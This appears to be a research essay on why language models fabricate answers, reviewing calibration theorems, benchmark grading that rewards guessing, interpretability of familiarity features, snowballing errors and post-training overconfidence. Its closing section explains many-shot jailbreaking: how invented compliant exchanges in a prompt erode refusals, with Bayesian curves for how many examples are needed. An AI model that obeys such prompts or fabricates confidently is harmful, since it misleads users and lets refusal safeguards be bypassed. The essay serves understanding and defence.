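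Their explanation is close to the argument for why training favours the mixture formula. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its most probable answer in all such cases. Pre-training should find this simple improvement if the model can predict what its answer will be before it starts writing. This implies two exceptions, and both appeared in the experiments. Calibration broke down when models reasoned step by step before answering, because they could not predict what answer the reasoning would produce. It also broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which has a different objective.

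The claim that a model fabricates while its posterior is correct is therefore well supported for base models giving short answers, but doubtful for assistants. Semantic entropy can still work on assistants because it only has to rank answers by uncertainty, which a model can do fairly well even if its probabilities are all too high.

### Why calibration implies fabrication

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a base model can't be calibrated and also avoid fabricating certain facts. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule would let anyone work out. Their example is a sentence saying that a named person had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Their set-up is deliberately generous to the model:

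- Each training document contains at most one such statement, and all of them are true.
- False statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones.
- After training, every statement that was not in the data is equally likely to be true.
- The model generates text without a prompt, so no misleading question can cause an error.

The proof starts from the Good–Turing estimate, in which the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is close to the probability that the next fact drawn will be new. If 20% of the restaurant statements in the training data appear once, about 20% of future true statements of this kind will be new to the model.

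Calibration here compares the model with real text. Group together all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group's total probability equals the share of real text that the group makes up. Since unseen truths make up 20% of real text, a calibrated model has to give roughly that much probability to unseen statements. It has no way to tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of the 20% goes to fabrications. With at least 99% probability,

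hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. A model can escape by giving unseen statements no probability at all. Its miscalibration is then 0.2, which cancels the 0.2 from the facts that appear once, and the bound no longer requires any fabrication. Kalai and Vempala accordingly warn against reading the theorem as a proof that hallucination is inevitable. They also show that a much higher lower bound is impossible, by describing an algorithm that memorises its training facts, spreads the estimated missing share evenly over everything else, and fabricates no more often than that share.

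Like the birthday example, the theorem shows that a model can have good probabilities and still make false statements. But it involves a different posterior, which is over the true distribution of facts given the training data. Kalai and Vempala use this posterior to analyse the model, which need not compute it. Their proof also has no prompt from which the model could infer a kind of text. The theorem therefore supports the claim about ignorance of the fact but provides no evidence about how the model chooses the form of its answer.

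The theorem also doesn't explain invented references, which are some of the best-known fabrications, because books, articles and court cases usually appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of these fabrications. The theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic either, since a model could learn the rule.

### Tests of the theorem

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of training facts that appeared only once. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one, on film facts such as the actor, director and year. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, fabrication rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The 50% rate is consistent with the theorem, despite being well below 100%, because miscalibration also increased.

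Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small Transformers on invented biographies and deliberately made the models miscalibrated. In one run, about 28% of the biographies appeared only once. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which pushed probability towards facts the model had already learned. Fabrication fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

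The data kept the same share of facts that appear once, so this is good causal evidence that fabrication depends partly on how closely a model matches its training distribution. But the timing of the repetition mattered in a way the theorem doesn't predict. Late repetition helped the T5 models but increased fabrication in the GPT-2 models, which did better with repetition at the start. Miscalibration makes a lower rate of fabrication possible but doesn't guarantee it.

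The theorem's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is unrealistic in science, where known facts make some guesses better than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace it with a "frontier" of statements that the data make plausible without settling. If γ is the average probability that the frontier statements a model generates are true, then

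expected discoveries / expected hallucinations = γ / (1 − γ)

When γ is one half, a model on the frontier makes one discovery for each hallucination. When the model's belief over birthdays is uniform, γ is 1/365, so the model gets one date right for every 364 it gets wrong. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on materials science and gene regulation data. They found that when a larger share of facts appeared only once in the training data, this led the models to correctly predict more results published after their knowledge cut-offs. Guessing beyond the data can produce true statements as well as false ones, depending on how much the data reveal about unseen cases.

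### Recognising valid answers, and exams that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang extended the theorem in their 2025 paper to cover prompts and answers of "I don't know". They start from a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. The test set is half valid statements and half errors chosen at random. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that

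generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / errors) − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold with the probability they have in the training distribution. It is also the rate at which the training loss changes if one scales all those probabilities up or down together, so it should be close to zero after good pre-training. If a birthday never appeared in training, the model cannot tell the right date from a wrong one. Its misclassification rate is near one half, and the bound on its error rate is then close to 1.

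For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues give each question its own probability of being answered in the training text, with "I don't know" making up the rest. That probability is 95% in the birthday example. A base model that matches the training text answers at the same rate, whether or not it has learned the fact. Here the theory supports the posterior reading's account of form, because the answering rate comes from the kind of text the question belongs to. However, the theory describes what a well-fitted model would do, without measuring how any model infers the form.

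The new bound is also useful for birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right date, so the 2024 bound subtracts 300/364, or 0.82, which usually leaves no positive lower bound. The new bound instead subtracts 2/364 plus a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows. With 100 million training examples and 20% of the questions appearing once, a calibrated model must get at least 18% wrong.

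The same paper describes other errors that the posterior reading does not explain. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although it contains one. The prompt includes everything needed to answer, so a correct posterior would not spread belief evenly across answers. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a poor model, noting that the related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word and counts correctly. They also attribute errors to problems that are too hard to compute, prompts unlike the training data, and false statements in the training data.

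*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that fabrication survives post-training because most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for errors. With t at 0.5, the penalty is one point, and the expected score for guessing a birthday falls to −0.995.

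Kalai and colleagues also use a posterior, which represents the test-taker's beliefs about the right answer. But in their explanation the grading rule, not the prompt, makes answering the better choice, so it is a rival explanation of why an assistant so often gives a date. In a base model the 95% would reflect how people write, while in an assistant it could reflect what developers rewarded. Their argument about incentives is convincing, but it is based on a proof and a survey of benchmarks, so it does not show how much of any particular assistant's guessing comes from grading.

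### Estimating the rate of fabrication from the model's own samples

If a model's predictions come from a posterior over tasks, we should be able to estimate from its samples how often it will go wrong. Jesson and colleagues developed a way to do this for prompts made of examples followed by a new question. In one case, the prompt contains four news snippets labelled "Sports", "Science", "World" and "Business", followed by an unlabelled fifth snippet about canoeists. Llama-2-7B answered 24 times and gave the correct label, "Sports", 18 times. Its wrong answers included "Olympics" and "Athletics", which suggests that the four examples did not make clear which labels the task allows.

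Their definition begins with the true task, which they call the mechanism. A likely set is a set of answers whose total probability under the true task is at least 1 − ε, and a hallucination is any answer outside it. If ε is 0.05 and the answers follow a bell curve, the likely set could be the middle 95% of the curve. The true hallucination rate is the probability that the model, given only the examples in the prompt, produces an answer outside this set.

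Nobody knows the true task in practice, so Jesson and colleagues average the hallucination rate over the posterior. Suppose the examples give a probability of 0.8 that the labels describe topics and 0.2 that they describe regions, and each task allows one label for the new snippet. A model that follows the posterior predictive gives the topic label 80% of the time. It therefore hallucinates 20% of the time if the task is topics and 80% of the time if it is regions. The posterior hallucination rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. If more examples raised the probability of topics to 0.99, the rate would fall to about 0.02.

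A language model does not report its posterior over tasks, so the method replaces each possible task with a long list of examples that the model generates itself. A theorem by Doob justifies this for a true Bayesian, because a long enough list of examples from a task identifies the task. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Let the model extend the prompt with imagined questions and answers. This longer prompt stands for one task drawn from the posterior.
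2. Sample answers to the real question after the longer prompt, and find the log-probability that cuts off the least likely fraction ε of them.
3. Sample answers to the real question after the original prompt, and count how many fall below that cut-off when the model scores them with the longer prompt.
4. Repeat with new imagined examples and average the results.

If the original examples make the task clear, the generated ones will continue it, and answers from the original prompt will still look likely. If the task is unclear, different runs will generate examples of different tasks, and many of those answers will look unlikely.

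Jesson and colleagues first tested this on a network trained to predict points on random curves, where they could calculate the true rate. The estimate followed the true rate closely when the prompt held few examples. With more examples, both fell, but the estimate was increasingly too low. Changing the number of samples did not help. They suggest that the network had not learned the exact distribution and was still sensitive to the order of the examples. The posterior rate and the true rate also differ by definition. In the example with topics and regions, the posterior rate is 0.32, but the true rate is 0.20 if the task is topics. The estimate was much closer to an exactly calculated posterior rate than to the true rate.

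They then gave Llama-2-7B between 2 and 32 examples from six language tasks. The estimate closely followed the actual error rate on three of them: judging sentiment, telling subjective from objective sentences, and sorting news by topic. It failed on the other three, a task with pairs of medical questions and two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where the model did little better than random guessing. Jesson and colleagues had expected the method to fail in such cases, because it assumes that the model's predictions approximate the right posterior predictive.

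The estimate did match a different measure on all six tasks, one that used real examples instead of imagined ones and let the model itself judge which answers were likely. So the model could predict how likely it would judge its answers to be after seeing more examples, even on tasks it could not do. This limits the method as a safeguard, since it detects uncertainty about the task but not a mistaken understanding of it. The match with error rates also required a large ε of 0.75, at which all but the most probable answers count as hallucinations.

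The method relies on sequences the model generates itself, as do the later reconstructions by Aswadi and colleagues, so drift in the model's predictions would distort the estimate. Jesson and colleagues used only five imagined examples per run on Llama-2-7B, which avoids long-run drift but perhaps not the early drift that Kim and colleagues later found in newer models. Post-training may have damaged the calibration of current assistants, so the estimate would need to be tested on them directly.

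### When the implied author is wrong

A model can also make a false statement when it has the information to answer correctly, if it infers that the text's writer would get the answer wrong. The model would still be presenting a falsehood as fact, but Jesson and colleagues' definition would not count this as a hallucination, because the inferred task can call for a false answer.

Suppose 10% of authors are unreliable on some medical question, and they are nine times as likely as reliable authors to use a prompt's loaded wording. Given that wording, the posterior assigns each group a probability of 50%. If unreliable authors repeat a certain myth 80% of the time and reliable ones do so 5% of the time, the model repeats it 42.5% of the time. Stronger clues that the author is unreliable would make the model repeat the myth in most of its answers. Unlike the invented birthdays, these false answers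 would agree with each other, so semantic entropy can miss them.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes that models do something like this. It hypothesizes that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style and consistency with certain facts, so a model can learn a truthful persona that covers many of them and infer from the prompt whether that persona applies. The paper limits its hypothesis to falsehoods that occur in the training data and excludes invented ones, so the hypothesis cannot explain the birthday case.

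One test of the idea used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, and questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Before Alpaca began each answer, a simple classifier used the model's activations to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose as the model processed more of the question and reached about 65%, better than chance. The classifier also beat chance within five of the six largest topic categories, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting which topics Alpaca knows more about.

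Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers and tested it on unrelated questions. Human judges rated 32% of its answers truthful before fine-tuning and 58% after. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the share to 7%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not make the model more truthful. Putting twenty truthful examples in the prompt also helped substantially, which fits the posterior reading better than the fine-tuning results do, because examples in a prompt leave the weights unchanged. But on a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. They also note that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so a model could improve partly by learning to say "no".

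Joshi and colleagues' cleanest evidence comes from small Transformers trained on arithmetic. Each equation carried the name of an invented author, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version of the data, some authors were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. The network then gave true answers for a truthful author even on an operator that author had never used in training. This generalisation disappeared in another version, where authors were truthful about different operators with no common pattern. In the first version, the researchers could read both the true and the false answer from the network's activations, whichever author it was imitating. They take this to mean that the network computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the author.

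This is good evidence that a network can learn and use a variable for an author's reliability when the data contain one. But the arithmetic data named the author, whereas a language model has to infer the author from the wording. The Alpaca classifier shows that the question carries some information about whether the answer will be true, but Joshi and colleagues did not change that information inside the model to see whether the answer changed. The experiments therefore make inference about unreliable authors a plausible cause of repeated misconceptions, but they do not show how many of an assistant's false answers come from it.

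## Why do models sometimes fabricate when they hold the right answer?

The posterior reading easily explains why models invent birthdays. It less easily explains why a model answers a question correctly under one wording but gives a wrong answer with high probability under another.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They kept only the trivia and search questions that a model consistently answered correctly over six attempts, then put a short preamble in front of each. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test. When the model's answer became wrong, the researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic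 entropy.

They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the larger base model Gemma 2 27B. For each model, they set the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above it. Most answers stayed right. By the paper's counts, the models got about 2% to 20% of the questions wrong, depending on the model, dataset and preamble.

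For example, the instruction-tuned Mistral correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the child's request it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99. A belief spread over many answers, as with the birthdays, can't explain this, because only 1% was left for all other answers, including Scholastic. The theorem that calibrated models must fabricate doesn't explain it either, because it concerns facts that the model could not have learned.

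The rates are probably too high, because some answers counted as errors are correct. The paper's six examples include two of these: "species richness" as the name for the number of species in an area, and Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, a part she played in the 2018 remake. The prompts also differed in more than the preamble, since the knowledge check included three worked examples and the later prompt only one.

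But the errors recur on the same questions more often than they would by chance. Among the TriviaQA questions on which Llama made a confident error after either preamble, 27% had one after both. Random sets of the same size overlapped by only 4%. In the final version of the paper, Simhi and colleagues also report that using a probe, a classifier applied to a model's internal activations, reduced these errors more than existing methods did.

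A defender of the posterior reading can reply that the preamble changes the inferred writer. A child's school project, for example, may suggest text by people who confuse authors with publishers. Suppose the plain question leaves odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a writer who gives the right answer. To shift those odds to 99 to 1 against, the preamble would have to be 891 times as likely from writers who give the wrong answer, a shift of 6.8 in log-odds. But the same preamble left most of the other answers unchanged, so it would have to imply a writer who is wrong about this publisher and right about most other things, rather than one who is generally unreliable.

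That reply is testable if the defender names the kind of writer in advance. Researchers could use half of the questions to estimate which mistakes the preamble makes more likely, then predict which answers will change in the other half. If every changed answer needs its own kind of writer, the reply would fit any result and is empty in the sense described in the first section. Simhi and colleagues did not run a test like this.

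*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) defines "delusions" as false answers to which a model gives unusually high belief, and describes them as persisting despite counterevidence. Persistence alone is consistent with Bayesian updating. If the odds of a false answer are 99 to 1, evidence that favours the truth by 20 to 1 still leaves those odds at about 5 to 1. A Bayesian account must still explain how the odds got so high in a model that can give the right answer.

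Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer even though its distribution favours the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* describes a case where the right answer, St Basil's Cathedral, could start with "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) or "St" (0.115). Together these were more probable than "Mos" (0.312), which began a competing answer, but "Mos" was the most probable single token. A decoding method that always picks the top token therefore produced the wrong answer. Such errors come from the decoding method, so they don't count against the posterior reading.

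The same paper reports that nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models assigned a probability of at least 0.2 to first tokens that fit the right answer in 16% to 47% of their wrong answers. The share rose with model size. In about 80% of these cases, the model chose a fitting first token and went wrong afterwards, so the probability may not mean that it nearly had the answer. For example, when the answer was Adam Smith and the model wrote "Adam Levine", the probability on "Adam" may have been for Levine rather than Smith. In the remaining cases, which made up only 3% to 10% of all errors, the first token was itself wrong.

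### A familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

In the birthday example, the form of the answer and the date were separate unknowns. Interpretability research has found a mechanism that affects the form based on whether a name is familiar.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many directions, only a few of them active at once. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In Gemma 2 they found one direction that was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The direction for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a supposed Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

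These directions were found in the base model, but changing them also affected the chat model. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of them, and removing that direction from the weights made it decline far fewer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use. The "unknown" direction also made the attention heads that look up facts about a name attend less to that name.

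Anthropic's researchers traced a similar mechanism in the company's own assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). When the model was given plain text to continue about an unknown person, Michael Batkin, it wrote that he plays pickleball. When it was asked about him as an assistant, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him. The researchers found that "can't answer" features are active by default whenever the prompt is formatted as a conversation with the assistant, and that features for known names and known answers suppress them. When they artificially increased the activity of the known-answer features for Batkin, the assistant named a seemingly random sport.

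This suggests how some fabrications arise in ordinary use. When asked to name a paper written by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, though the model evidently had no correct title ready. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the features stayed inactive and the model responded that it could not name a paper.

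This mechanism can be described as inference with a poor approximation, one that ignores part of the evidence. Familiarity is useful evidence about whether a model can answer. But if a model can answer 90% of questions about familiar names and 5% of questions about unfamiliar ones, a mechanism that registers only familiarity will treat the Karpathy question as 90% answerable. A better one would also use the result of the search for a title. Ferrando and colleagues found evidence of this kind in Gemma 2B's chat version. A direction active just before the answer separated correct from wrong answers with a score of 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5, but the model still gave the wrong answers.

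But this is inference about whether the network has stored an answer, whereas the latent variable in the posterior reading is a fact about the text, such as who wrote it. As with birthdays, a base model would express ignorance about as often as its training text does, regardless of what the model has stored. Names unfamiliar to the model may also be obscure to human writers, so the two kinds of ignorance could be somewhat correlated, but models learn to decline when they lack an answer mainly through post-training. The mixture formula neither predicts this mechanism nor rules it out. Describing it as a learned switch with an imperfect trigger fits the present evidence just as well and requires fewer assumptions.

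A defender could make the Bayesian description precise by measuring, for new names, how often the model has the requested fact at each strength of the familiarity signal. If the description is correct, the log-odds of answering should rise in step with the log-odds of having the fact, and small artificial changes to the signal should have the same effect as natural ones.

The published interventions are too crude to check this. Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice as large as the activations, and Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong interventions. Raising the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline a question about Michael Jordan, which suggests the known circuit is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their cases show that the mechanism exists, but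 not what share of fabrications it causes.

### When common patterns override the prompt

A person asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because the distance is short, although the car has to get there too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes such errors to patterns that are frequent in pretraining. The paper measures an error by its "inference loss", the total variation distance between the model's distribution P and an ideal distribution P* for the same prompt z:

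ℓ(z) = ½ Σ |P(y | z) − P*(y | z)|, summed over every continuation y

The model's distribution follows the mixture formula, with pairs of a key and a task as the latent variable. A key k is a cue in the prompt, such as "50 metres", and a task t is what the cue calls for, such as choosing how to travel a short distance. The prior on a pair, π(k, t), is the frequency of the key in the pretraining text times the frequency of the task given that key. For a frequent but misleading pair (the shortcut) and the correct pair, the paper derives the approximate bound

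P(shortcut answer | z) / P(right answer | z) ≳ [π(shortcut pair) / π(correct pair)] × [confidence of the shortcut / confidence of the correct path]

If the model gives the shortcut answer a higher probability than the right answer, the loss is at least half the sum of two margins. The first is how much more probable the shortcut answer is under the model, and the second is how much more probable the right answer is under the ideal predictor. Suppose the model gives the shortcut answer 0.7 and the right answer 0.3, while the ideal predictor gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The margins are 0.4 and 0.9, so the loss is at least 0.65.

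The bound assumes that once the choice is between the two candidates, the rest of the prompt does not change their relative weight. This removes most of the inference from the Bayesian model. Suppose the shortcut pair is 100 times as frequent, but the prompt is 1,000 times as likely under the correct pair. Bayes' rule then favours the correct pair by 10 to 1. The assumption drops the factor of 1,000, leaving odds of 100 to 1 for the shortcut, so the theorem describes a failure to update on the prompt.

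The paper defends the assumption for cues that rarely appeared together in pretraining. It also shows that the assumption can be relaxed. If the prompt can only change the odds by a limited factor, a large enough difference in frequency still outweighs the prompt's effect. That is plausible, but the explanation depends on the limit on updating, which doesn't come from Bayes' rule.

The main experiment used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fit both scientists, added one fact that ruled one of them out, and asked which scientist was being described. Separate questions tested whether each model knew the decisive facts about both scientists. The models had no web access.

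| Model | Errors, little or no reasoning | Same, where both facts were known | Errors, more reasoning | Same, where both facts were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 34.5% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 10.3% | 6.3% |

Gemini's lead may be misleading because Gemini helped write the questions. Across all the settings, though, 36% to 80% of the errors occurred on questions where the model had both facts. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could compare the facts when the prompt supplied them, but did not reliably retrieve and use them when given only the names.

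In a second set of 500 everyday choices, similar to the car wash, the prompt included the decisive constraint. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These failures fit the paper's theory more closely, because the models did not have to recall obscure facts.

Uncertainty predicts such errors poorly. Semantic entropy scored 0.53 at separating Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from its right ones on the scientist questions, compared with the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported on ordinary questions.

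There is good evidence that models fail to use facts they have, but much less evidence that frequency is the reason. The paper tested a simple version of the frequency account by scoring each scientist's fame from the views, length and links of their Wikipedia page. If the prior followed fame, models should err more often when the wrong candidate was more famous. They erred less often in all eight settings. With little reasoning, Claude's error rate was 17% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% when it was not.

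The paper concludes that the shortcut is an association between a particular person and a particular attribute, not a preference for famous names. This could be right, but the explanation replaces a prior that failed with one that nobody has measured, and the paper acknowledges that it observed neither the pretraining frequencies nor the posterior over keys and tasks. Researchers can attribute any error to a misspecified prior if they choose the prior after seeing the error. With a model whose training text is public, they could count the associations first and then predict which questions the model will get wrong.

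### Errors that grow from the model's own mistakes

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can give a false justification after its first word gives a wrong answer. GPT-4 wrongly stated that 9677 is not prime, then explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and in a separate conversation GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

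"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, and ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%. They then justified each wrong answer with a false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% as false and GPT-4 identified 87%.

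The initial error and the false explanation have different causes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a Transformer cannot solve hard primality or flight-connection problems in a single step, so its first word is partly a guess. The prompt contains everything needed to answer, so the error comes from limited computation and belongs to the Bayes gap. The model then gives a false explanation because it was trained to write text consistent with what came before. Once it has written that a prime number is "not prime", it can only retract the answer or invent a factorisation, because a prime has no factors other than 1 and itself.

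The posterior reading explains the second step well. Suppose a model gives a number a 50% chance of being prime, and writers who state an answer are right 95% of the time. After the words "not prime", the model's probability that the number is composite rises to 95%. This inference is sensible if the writer checked the number. If the model picked the words at random, they contain no new information about the number, but the formula for predicting text is the same in both cases.

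Such a jump doesn't violate the martingale property. The model would write "prime" half the time and "not prime" the other half, so the probability it assigns to "prime" would go to 0.95 or 0.05, and the average would still be 0.5. A model can pass the martingale test and still give a false explanation for every wrong guess.

Telling the models to reason step by step before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced error rates to at most 10% on the prime questions and 30% on the flight questions. But when GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, about 95% of those answers contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. Sampling each token instead of always choosing the most probable one made little difference.

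Later work finds the same tendency in longer outputs. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the factual claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. At 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. The larger model was still more reliable in both situations, despite what the paper's title suggests. After a supported claim, its rate of unsupported claims was 0.29, compared with 0.74 for the smallest model. Multiplying by the ratios gives rates after an unsupported claim of about 0.50 and 0.80.

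Chakrabarti also found that the model's uncertainty rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then fell by half within one token. The unsupported claims that directly followed had about 30% lower semantic entropy than the first and were nearly four times as common. This is what one would expect if the model treats its first invention as established. Adjusting the token probabilities removed 35% to 74% of the later errors, but the adjustment relied on a stronger model's probabilities, so some of the improvement may have come from that model's knowledge.

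Long tasks with many simple steps show a related effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that Gemma3 12B could keep going longer when it saw only its most recent turns, and so fewer of its own mistakes. Prompting models to check themselves did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier research found the effect regardless of model size, but not when models reasoned before answering. If the effect occurs because the model infers that the transcript has an error-prone author, reasoning must somehow override that inference, and the posterior reading doesn't explain how.

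*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a rival explanation in which a false statement strengthens learned associations between pieces of text and a wrong output. In its example, a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. To test the two explanations against each other, researchers could put the same false claim in a prompt and attribute it either to an expert or to someone who is usually wrong. A model that infers how far to trust the text should discount the claim when it comes from the unreliable source, while simple association should give the claim about the same influence in both cases.

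### Confidence before and after post-training

The studies of confident errors support Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that post-training damages calibration. With the child's preamble, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5. After instruction tuning, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* compared base and instruction-tuned models of many sizes on errors where the right answer had substantial probability but the model chose a first token that did not fit it. In the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion. In the instruction-tuned Llama models, it rose from 0.33 to 0.49. In base models of the same sizes, it stayed near 0.30. The largest Qwen model is from an older generation than the others, so the Qwen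 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the difference between base and tuned models appears in both families.

The paper also reports good calibration for seven instruction-tuned models, but it used a different measure from Nakkiran and colleagues. It compared the probability a model gave to the right answer, which requires the answer key, with how often the model was right. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in whichever answer the model favoured. A model can do well on the first measure and still be overconfident when it is wrong.

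A defender can say that post-training changed the prior, but that alone would fit any change in confidence. A more specific proposal is that post-training sharpens the distribution, as if raising every probability to a power above one and rescaling. With a power of 4, a model that gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would then give them 0.84 and 0.16. If the original probabilities were calibrated, the model's top answer would still be right 60% of the time, but its confidence would be 84%. Researchers could test this proposal by fitting the power on some questions and checking it on others.

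Sharpening cannot change which answer is most probable, so it could explain why a tuned model assigns such high probability to a wrong answer, but not why a preamble made that answer the most probable one. The examples from Simhi and colleagues are consistent with this. The three base models gave their wrong answers with probabilities of 0.31 to 0.49, and the three tuned models gave theirs with probabilities of 0.89 to 0.99. A preamble could therefore already switch a model's answer before post-training, though with much lower confidence.

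## Do examples in the prompt overturn refusals at the rate Bayes' rule predicts?

Bayes' rule gives little guidance on a preamble such as the child's school project, because nobody knows how likely each kind of writer is to use it. Examples are easier to study because researchers can vary their number. In a many-shot jailbreak, the prompt contains tens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests that developers train models to refuse, followed by a real request of that kind. On the posterior reading, each exchange is evidence that the assistant in the transcript complies, so the probability of refusal should fall along a predictable curve as exchanges are added.

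### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the latent variable c has only two values. In the harmful mode, h, the assistant complies with harmful requests, and in the safe mode, s, it refuses them. Dividing Bayes' rule for one mode by Bayes' rule for the other removes p(x). If the examples are independent once the mode is fixed, each one then adds its own term to the log-odds:

log [p(h | x) / p(s | x)] = log [p(h) / p(s)] + Σ log [p(example | h) / p(example | s)], summed over the examples

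Call the prior log-odds b, and let w be the average evidence from one example, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). After n examples, the probability of the harmful mode is

p(h | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − w·n))

With a prior of 0.001, b is −6.91. If w is 0.3, each example multiplies the odds by 1.35. The probability of the harmful mode is then 2% after 10 examples, passes 50% at about 23 and exceeds 99% at 40. If the evidence from n examples instead grows as 0.3 × √n, the probability doesn't reach 50% until about 530 examples.

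| Examples | Harmful mode, evidence grows with n | Harmful mode, evidence grows with √n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 23 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 99.4% | 0.7% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 2.0% |
| 530 | almost 100% | 50% |

The middle column is calculated by exact Bayesian inference from independent examples. Each example adds the same amount to the log-odds, so a lower prior shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. A tenfold lower prior would delay the crossing from 23 examples to 31.

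### The first curves

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested models from 2023, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, around 128 examples were enough for all five models they compared to give the undesirable answers. On several tasks with Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The average negative log-probability of a harmful response followed a power law in the number of examples n:

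average of −log P = C · n^(−α) + K

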